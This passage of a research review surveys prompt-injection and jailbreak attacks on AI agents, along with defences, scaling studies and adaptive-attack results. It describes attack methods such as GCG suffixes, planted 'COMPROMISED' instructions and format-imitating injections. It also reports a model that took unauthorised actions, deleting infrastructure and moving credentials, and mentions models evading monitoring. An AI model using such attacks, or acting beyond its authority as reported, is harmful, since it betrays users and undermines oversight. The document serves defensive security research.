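High scores on injection tests also don't mean that a model is careful in general. NeuralTrust notes that GPT-5.6 Sol took actions its users hadn't authorised more often than GPT-5.5 did, including deleting infrastructure and moving credentials, with no attacker involved. OpenAI attributes this to the model's greater persistence. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests at about the same rate as other recent Claude models, though it was the company's most robust model on an outside test of indirect injection. If better general judgement had produced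 the gain against injections, we might expect these other behaviours to have improved too.

### Warnings, labels and filters

Companies that build agents usually can't retrain the model, but they can change what surrounds it. Nguyen and colleagues evaluated five defences of this kind in INFUSE, their test of long jobs. They used 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, because a defence's benefit can't be measured where attacks already fail. They ran the tests on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini, and three smaller models that anyone can download.

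| Defence | Average attack success (judge) |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Explicit warnings not to follow injected instructions | 14.3% |
| Labels that mark where each piece of text came from | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing the text before the model reads it | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a filter | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a filter | 44.0% |

The simplest defence, a warning, worked best, lowering the attacks' success rate by 44 percentage points. A warning adds no skill to the model, so these agents must already have been able to resist many of the attacks that succeeded without it. Similarly, a reminder about security can make the programs that coding models write safer.

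The filters did badly because their makers designed them to look for things like threats or requests for weapons in conversations. An instruction to install a package from a new address contains nothing of the kind. Paraphrasing is meant to break up an attacker's careful wording, but it keeps the meaning of the malicious instruction. For two of the models it slightly raised attack success, possibly because the paraphrased instructions were easier to follow.

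The effect on usefulness varied greatly between models. With warnings, the share of user tasks completed rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o mini, probably because agents that ignored the attacker had more time for the user. It fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Labels lowered it by 18.3 points for Gemma and 3.6 points for GPT-4o mini. A company would therefore have to test a warning on its own model before relying on it, since a warning that makes one agent more useful can make another too cautious to do its job.

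We shouldn't expect the full reduction elsewhere, because the researchers picked the hardest cases, where there was most room to improve. For four of the five models, the tests of warnings, labels and paraphrasing covered only seven of the ten tasks. Also, nobody rewrote the attacks after learning what the warning said.

### When attackers revise their attacks

Researchers have overestimated defences before by testing them with fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against injection and related attacks. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team revised its attacks according to how each defence responded, using automated search for some and people for others. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded.

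The defences included warnings in the prompt, special training and filters. Their common weakness was that their designers had mostly tested them against attacks written before the defence existed. A filter that blocks every known attack may have learned only what those attacks look like, and an attacker who sees an attempt fail will try something that looks different. Dziemian and colleagues give this as a reason for repeating their competition with new scenarios instead of publishing a fixed test.

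The result shows that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how a defence will perform against the attackers who matter most. It does not prove that defence is hopeless. Experts may often succeed after many attempts while an ordinary criminal rarely does, and a defence that forces an attacker to spend days on each target has some value.

Self-play is partly a response to this problem, because the training includes an attacker that adapts. Nasr later worked on GPT-Red. Only outside testing can show whether an attacker with a different approach would find weaknesses that GPT-Red never explored.

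### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

Another approach assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled and limits the damage when it is. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known design, CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

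1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the address and the document's name, fetches the document, and sends it.
2. A second model reads the notes and picks out the address and the name. It has no tools, so it can't act on anything it reads.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
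4. Before each action, the software checks that record against a security policy. The policy might allow a confidential document to go only to people who already have access to it.

If an attacker adds a line to the notes asking the assistant to delete the user's files, nothing happens, because the program has no step that deletes files. An attacker might instead replace Bob's address with another one, which the second model would then pass on. The plan alone wouldn't prevent this, but the policy check would stop the email because the new recipient has no right to the document.

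This brings language models closer to the solution for SQL injection, where the database receives the command separately from the user's text. The models still can't reliably separate instructions from data, but the software around them does, including for attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

CaMeL makes agents somewhat less useful. It completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss is likely to be greater when an agent can't plan before it reads. For example, an agent asked to fix a failing program should read the error message and then decide what to do next, which is hard to do with a fixed plan.

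CaMeL also doesn't protect the content of what the assistant writes. In the urgent-email example, it would stop an injected instruction from marking the contract notice as read, since the user never asked for that. But the model that reads the emails could still leave the deadline out of the summary. Someone must also set the policies for who may receive what, and a careless policy would repeat the file-sharing program's original mistake.

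Who gets the protection also depends on who controls the software around the model. NeuralTrust points out that OpenAI's safety case for GPT-5.6 relies heavily on safeguards that run outside the model, on OpenAI's own servers. A company that builds its own agent with the same model has to build equivalent safeguards or do without them.

### Does capability deserve some of the credit?

Targeted security work may succeed only because models have become good enough to learn from it. Training with SecAlign, for example, reduced attack success more on the larger of two Llama models. If that is typical, general competence and targeted work increase each other's effects, and there may be no single answer to how much each contributed.

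An invented example shows the difficulty. The figures are attack success rates:

| | No security training | Security training |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | 30% | 15% |
| More capable model | 28% | 5% |

A developer who both increases capability and adds the training, moving from the top left to the bottom right, cuts attack success by 25 percentage points. Capability accounts for 2 of those points and training for 23 if we count capability first, or 10 and 15 if we count training first. Both calculations are correct, but the bottom-left figure matters most to a developer deciding what to do, because a more capable model without the training would be almost as easy to hijack as the old one.

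GPT-Red fits this pattern. A weak model could not have invented its attacks, and a weak defender might not have learned a general lesson from them. The proofs for the 123 libraries fit it too. In both cases, better models made the security work more productive, so the objection is right that capability has contributed. But it contributed through the security work, and we should not expect the same gains from capability in a company that skipped that work.

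Some of the other gains needed little capability. In INFUSE, Qwen3 4B, the smallest of the five models, had the lowest attack success rate after warnings, at 1.4%. But it was also fairly hard to hijack without warnings and may have been too weak to finish some attacks, so the low rate can't be credited to the warnings alone. The evidence from design is firmer. *CapLite* stopped every attack on 15 small models, and a memory-safe language protects code whoever writes it.

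More capable models also help attackers. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that outsiders can't use its skills, but a group with a strong model and enough computing power could train its own attacker. GPT-5.6 became robust by training against the best attacker OpenAI could build in the first half of 2026, and later attackers will have better models to start from.

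## Will scaling alone make agents safer?

Scaling alone probably won't make agents safer. Larger models are not reliably harder to hijack unless developers also train them to resist attacks. Scaling seems to make that training more effective, and it gives developers better tools for securing systems. But it also gives attackers better tools, and people give more capable agents tasks that expose them to more attacks.

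Someone who expects scaling to make agents safer may have any of these claims in mind:

- Larger models become robust without any security work.
- Scaling makes security training work better.
- More capable models help people secure software and other models.

A developer could skip security work only if larger models became robust without it, so experiments on models with no security training are the best test of whether scaling alone makes agents safer. GPT-Red and the AI-written proofs are good evidence that capable models can help with security, but in both cases people had to decide to use the models for security work.

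### More than computing power

Scaling once meant mainly larger models, more data and more computing power. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, accounts for most of the recent growth in what models can do. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

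Kaplan uses three older Claude models to illustrate how much reinforcement learning can improve a model after pretraining, the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after that stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

Companies also use these later stages to train models to resist attacks, so researchers need models that differ in size and little else to isolate the effect of size.

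### Larger models without security training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment of this kind in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They mainly used Pythia, a family of ten models with the same basic design and training data and up to about 12 billion parameters. They trained each model to classify texts, for example as spam or ordinary email, and then attacked it by adding a short string to the end of each text.

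Their strongest attack, GCG, starts with ten arbitrary tokens (words or pieces of words). It uses the model's internal calculations to find replacements that push the model towards the wrong answer, keeps the best one, and repeats. The researchers counted only texts the model had classified correctly before the attack, so they didn't mistake a lack of skill for a lack of robustness.

Size helped on some tasks but not on others:

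- When models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack worked almost every time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest.
- When they identified spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.
- When they judged which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference.

Results for Qwen2.5, a newer model family, were also mixed. Larger Qwen models were consistently more robust on only one test, in which the attacker tried to get answers to harmful requests. The models in that test had already received safety training, which Howe and colleagues think explains the trend.

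Tests of prompt injection, which are closer to what an agent faces than spam classification or strings of meaningless tokens, have also found no steady improvement with size. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested several Qwen2.5 models with 480 prompts built from 40 injected instructions. Attacks worked 47.0% of the time on the model with 7 billion parameters and 42.5% on the one with 14 billion. They worked only 27.1% of the time on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that was about as good at the ordinary task. Changing families made a much larger difference than doubling the size. However, the researchers had compressed the largest Qwen model to fit on their hardware, which may have affected its result.

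*RIPA* (2026) tested injections on models that control robots. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters followed every kind of injection every time. Two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, never followed an injection that openly told them to ignore their instructions, but they followed every injection that used line breaks or imitated the format of the prompt. The smaller models had apparently learned to reject a familiar kind of wording, which gives some protection, but not against an attacker who can reword the text.

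Size can also help against one type of attack and not another. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found this by measuring the computing power needed to break Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A developer can't assume that a larger model will be more robust on a new task or against a new attack.

### Larger models with security training

The evidence that scaling makes security training work better is stronger. Howe and colleagues also put their models through adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against it. Each round had three steps:

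1. Attack the current version of the model and add 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool.
2. Put together 1,000 training examples from the pool and from ordinary texts.
3. Train the model to give the right answer to all of them.

On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, so they learned more from each example. But each round took so much more computing power on a larger model that the total was still higher.

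If skilled people have to write the attacks used for training, a model that learns from fewer of them has an advantage. If a program can generate attacks easily, computing power is more likely to be the limit, and a small model takes less of it to protect.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalysed the data from these experiments to compare the compute needed for the defence with the compute used in pretraining. The defence had to bring attack success down to 10% and keep it there, without making the model noticeably worse at its ordinary task. Larger models needed a smaller fraction of their pretraining compute to achieve this.

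For film reviews, the compute needed for defence grew as pretraining compute to the power of 0.35. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute would therefore multiply the compute needed for defence by about 2.2 (10^0.35). The estimate is imprecise, with an interval for the exponent of 0.15 to 0.54, or a multiple of 1.4 to 3.5. Even at the top of that range, defence would take up a smaller share of the developer's compute for a larger model.

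The two analyses are compatible, because a larger model costs more to protect in total but less as a share of what the developer has already spent. For a company deciding whether it can afford security training on its next model, the share probably matters more.

Larger models were also better at applying what they had learned to a slightly different attack. Howe and colleagues trained models to resist attack strings at the end of a text, then moved the string to a point 90% of the way through. The large models kept most of their robustness, while the small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the researchers moved the string to the beginning, no model of any size reliably resisted it.

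The quality of the attacks used in training mattered at every size. One version trained models on strings of random tokens, a much weaker attack than GCG, and in the reanalysis no model trained this way met the 10% target against GCG. Small models gained more than large ones from this weak training. Scaling makes good security training more productive, but it can't make up for poor training attacks, the problem OpenAI built GPT-Red to solve.

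### What attack and defence cost

Attackers can also use more computing power. Howe and colleagues calculated how much an attacker needed to maintain a 2% success rate as the developer did more adversarial training. For every model size they studied, when the developer doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more too, but less than twice as much as before.

As a hypothetical example, if the amount an attacker must spend grows with the square root of what the developer spends on defence, a developer who spends 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. The model would become harder to attack, but the developer's spending would grow faster than the attacker's.

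Defence can still be practical. In the spam test, an attack that used a millionth of the computing power of pretraining worked about half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth, or about as much as ten such attacks, an attack of that strength worked less than 10% of the time. The developer does this training once, while an attacker who uses this method has to repeat the computation for every text. Attackers can avoid some of that computation by finding one attack that works in many places, as competitors did in 2026.

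The balance also shifted towards the defender as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, sufficiently large models with adversarial training will take more compute to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating from models with at most 12 billion parameters, and the defender did worse when the attack differed from the one used in training. Their prediction also assumes adversarial training, so it supports combining scaling with security work rather than relying on scaling alone.

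### When attackers improve too

These experiments hold the method of attack fixed while the model grows. In practice, attackers use language models too, so *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) varied the capability of both the attacker and the target. The paper studied jailbreaks, which are attempts by a user to get a model to produce something its developer has ruled out. It tested more than 600 pairs, drawn from 22 attacker models, which had been trained not to refuse such work, and 29 target models. In each pair, the attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

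More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Against any one target, success depended on the gap between the attacker's and target's scores, and it fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker.

To describe this pattern, the researchers convert each score and success rate, p, to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. Their typical curve, taken from the middle of those for the different targets, is:

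logit(success rate) = 1.73 × (logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)) − 0.79

They use the formula to forecast how well a human attacker will do against future models, assuming the attacker's skill corresponds to an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. The table shows the formula's results for that attacker and a stronger one.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Attacker at 89.8% | Attacker at 95% |
|---|---|---|
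| 80% | 64% | 87% |
| 89.8% | 31% | 63% |
| 95% | 11% | 31% |
| 98% | 2% | 8% |

As targets get better, the success rate of an attacker who never improves falls from 64% to 2%, but the rate stays at 31% if the attacker keeps up with the target. The formula predicts that scaling protects models from attackers who fall behind, and that each new model available to attackers makes the models already in use less secure.

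Capability and robustness are much more closely linked in the jailbreak study by Panfilov and colleagues than in the injection competitions. They report that their curve accounts for 83% of the variance in how vulnerable the targets were, though only after they excluded four early Llama models. One possible reason is that attackers use jailbreaks to make requests that companies have long trained their models to refuse. An injected instruction to install a package may look harmless, so a model has less reason to refuse it.

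Capability may not fully explain the pattern either. The targets came from different companies and periods, so the more capable ones may also have had better safety training. The four excluded models were much more robust than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues think this was because of heavy safety training, which also made the Llama 2 models refuse some harmless requests. Later Llama models were more capable but lacked this extra robustness.

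The forecast for human attackers is less certain than the formula suggests. A person's skill at manipulating a model doesn't correspond to any exam score, and people learn from each success. Attackers' success rates correlated more closely with scores in social science subjects, such as psychology, than with scores in science and engineering, so persuasion may matter more than technical knowledge. Models trained specifically to attack, like GPT-Red, may also do much better than their general ability would predict. When scores approach 100%, a few faulty exam questions can greatly change the predicted success rate.

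### More time to reason

Another way to scale is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They changed only how much the models reasoned, without adversarial training for these tasks or telling the models anything about the attacks.

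In one simple test of indirect injection, the model had to use a web page to answer a factual question. The page contained the answer, along with planted instructions to reply "COMPROMISED" instead. As the model reasoned for longer, the attack success rate fell to zero in most versions of the test. Reasoning also helped in arithmetic tasks where the attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer.

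Forty people also tried to get o1-preview to break OpenAI's content rules, without knowing how much reasoning the model was using. They looked for 20 successful attacks at each of five levels, then tried each attack at the other four levels:

| Level of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

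The largest amount of reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts an attacker needed, from 11 to 23. That is a useful gain, but an attacker can still succeed in an afternoon.

Longer reasoning didn't help when the rules were ambiguous. In one test, an automated attacker tried to get information that could be used for harm. It removed the signs of bad intent from its requests, asking, for example, for a general comparison of ways to stay private online. This worked within a few attempts, no matter how long the model reasoned. The researchers attributed this to disagreement over what counted as a violation, since answering the reworded question might not break OpenAI's rules.

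Zaremba and colleagues' explanation of their results suggests a limit on how far those results apply to agents. To resist an attack, a model has to tell apart the sources of text in front of it, have rules that cover the situation, know those rules, and apply them correctly. They argue that more reasoning helps with applying the rules but does not solve the other problems. An instruction to reply "COMPROMISED" to a factual question is plainly out of place, but a line planted in a project's setup notes is harder to spot. A model that takes the line for part of its job may only reason more carefully about how to carry it out.

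More reasoning can help the attacker. In some of the arithmetic tests, attacks at first succeeded more often as reasoning increased, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to work out what the attacker wanted. Attackers can also try to make a model reason less, and one such attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar limits in smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Longer reasoning protected these models too, but it made them less robust when outsiders could see the reasoning as well as the answer. A model that keeps a secret out of its answer may still have written it down while reasoning, and more reasoning gives it more chances to do so.

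*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) may help explain why the benefits vary so much. It found that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that differences in model size don't account for this. It hypothesizes that reasoning helps a model follow its security rules when the attack resembles the model's training data. If that is right, reasoning makes security training more valuable but can't replace it.

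Extra reasoning has had little effect in tests with human attackers, both in the 2025 competition and in Dziemian and colleagues' comparison on Kimi K2, where 30% of attacks worked with reasoning and 35% without. The Kimi comparison may understate the benefit, because people had developed some of the attacks against the reasoning version and none against the other.

### Lower rates and more attacks

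Even if scaling does lower the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks can rise. Suppose a company replaces an agent that attackers hijack 1.3% of the time with one that they hijack 0.5% of the time. Those were the rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 competition. The new agent is more capable, so the company gives it access to more email accounts and websites, and the number of hostile inputs it reads rises from 1,000 to 10,000. (These input numbers are invented.)

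| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Hostile inputs | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected successful attacks | 13 | 50 |

The attack success rate has fallen by more than 60%, but the expected number of successful attacks has almost quadrupled because the new agent reads many more hostile inputs. It could read up to 2,600 of them before its expected number of successful attacks exceeded the old agent's. At 10,000 inputs, the attack success rate would have to be 0.13% to match the old agent's total.

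Attacks would probably succeed less often in practice, because most attackers know much less about their target than the competitors did. But Dziemian and colleagues point out that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, so even a low success rate can be a serious risk.

The new agent may still be the better choice. If it does ten times as much work, each task is less likely to end in a hijacking than before. But for anyone worried about the total damage from hijacked agents, the 50 successful attacks matter more than the lower risk per task.

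Total damage also depends on what each attack achieves. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five models. Jailbreaks often make a model worse at the attacker's task, but this loss was smaller in more capable models, and the best models lost almost nothing on questions that tested knowledge. The study didn't cover injection, but a more capable agent can also do more for an attacker who hijacks it.

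### Optimists and sceptics

The most optimistic forecast comes from Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who in 2025 described a future in which nobody can jailbreak AI systems. Panfilov and colleagues note that this forecast came with no empirical evidence, and they make a narrower prediction. They expect any attacker whose abilities stay fixed, such as a person working without AI, to become less effective as models improve. One reason is that safety measures are getting stronger. The other is that smarter models are better at following guidelines and working out what a user intends.

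The best reply comes from Panfilov and colleagues' own results. Attackers' abilities don't stay fixed, because they can use new models too, and the study showed that fewer than 1,500 training examples were enough to remove a model's refusals. Even if the leading companies usually have better models than attackers do, that may not keep the gap open for the many businesses that run their agents on smaller, cheaper models, because an attacker can use the best model available against them.

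Zaremba and colleagues accept that scaling up pretraining had done little for robustness, but argue that longer reasoning may bring the benefits of scale to security. Their results support this when the rules are clear and the attacks are obvious, but a sceptic would reply that attackers will choose the unclear cases.

In a 2024 talk quoted by Zaremba and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini said of research on attacks against machine learning that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Carlini was later one of the researchers who broke 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. One reason to expect continued trouble, given by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is that language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. Because some attacks worked on many different models, Dziemian and colleagues argue that developers need to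 limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text away from decisions, as well as training the models.

The best reply to the sceptics is that models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are much harder to hijack than models were when Carlini gave his talk. A model doesn't need to separate instructions from data perfectly if it recognises nearly all attacks and other safeguards limit the damage from the rest. But this is stronger evidence for security work than for scaling, because the companies trained these models to resist attacks.

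Andy Zou, who led the 2025 competition, holds a position between the two. In a talk that year, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) said that agents were "nowhere near the level of reliability that we want", since participants had broken every agent in the competition. But Zou also called some recent models' progress incredible and was "generally hopeful" that researchers would solve the problem with a lot more work.

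Some of this disagreement is about how much security is enough. Optimists mostly point to falling attack success rates, while sceptics want assurance that an agent will withstand an attacker who keeps trying. An attack success rate of 0.5% may be acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters, where a mistake does little harm, but it would be much too high for one that can move a company's money.

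Experiments could address other disagreements. *CoDeL* (2026) tested injections that take effect only later in a conversation, using only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *CoDeL* conjectures that larger models would detect sooner that something had gone wrong, but might also be more likely to follow a plausible instruction. Nobody yet knows which effect would be stronger.

### A model's own aims

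Resistance to injection is only one part of safety. An injection test measures whether an outsider can turn a model against its user. It does not measure what the model would do without an attacker, or whether its aims match its developer's intentions. A model could ignore every planted instruction and still take actions its user never authorised, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did.

None of the experiments on size, reasoning or attackers' ability measured how a model's own aims change as it becomes more capable. Those aims could get better or worse while the model became more resistant to injection. Kaplan treats alignment, the problem of giving models the right aims, as still uncertain, and warns against letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic wants companies to track how capable their models are, how well the models can evade monitoring,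 and how much of the work of developing new AI the models do, none of which an attack success rate measures.
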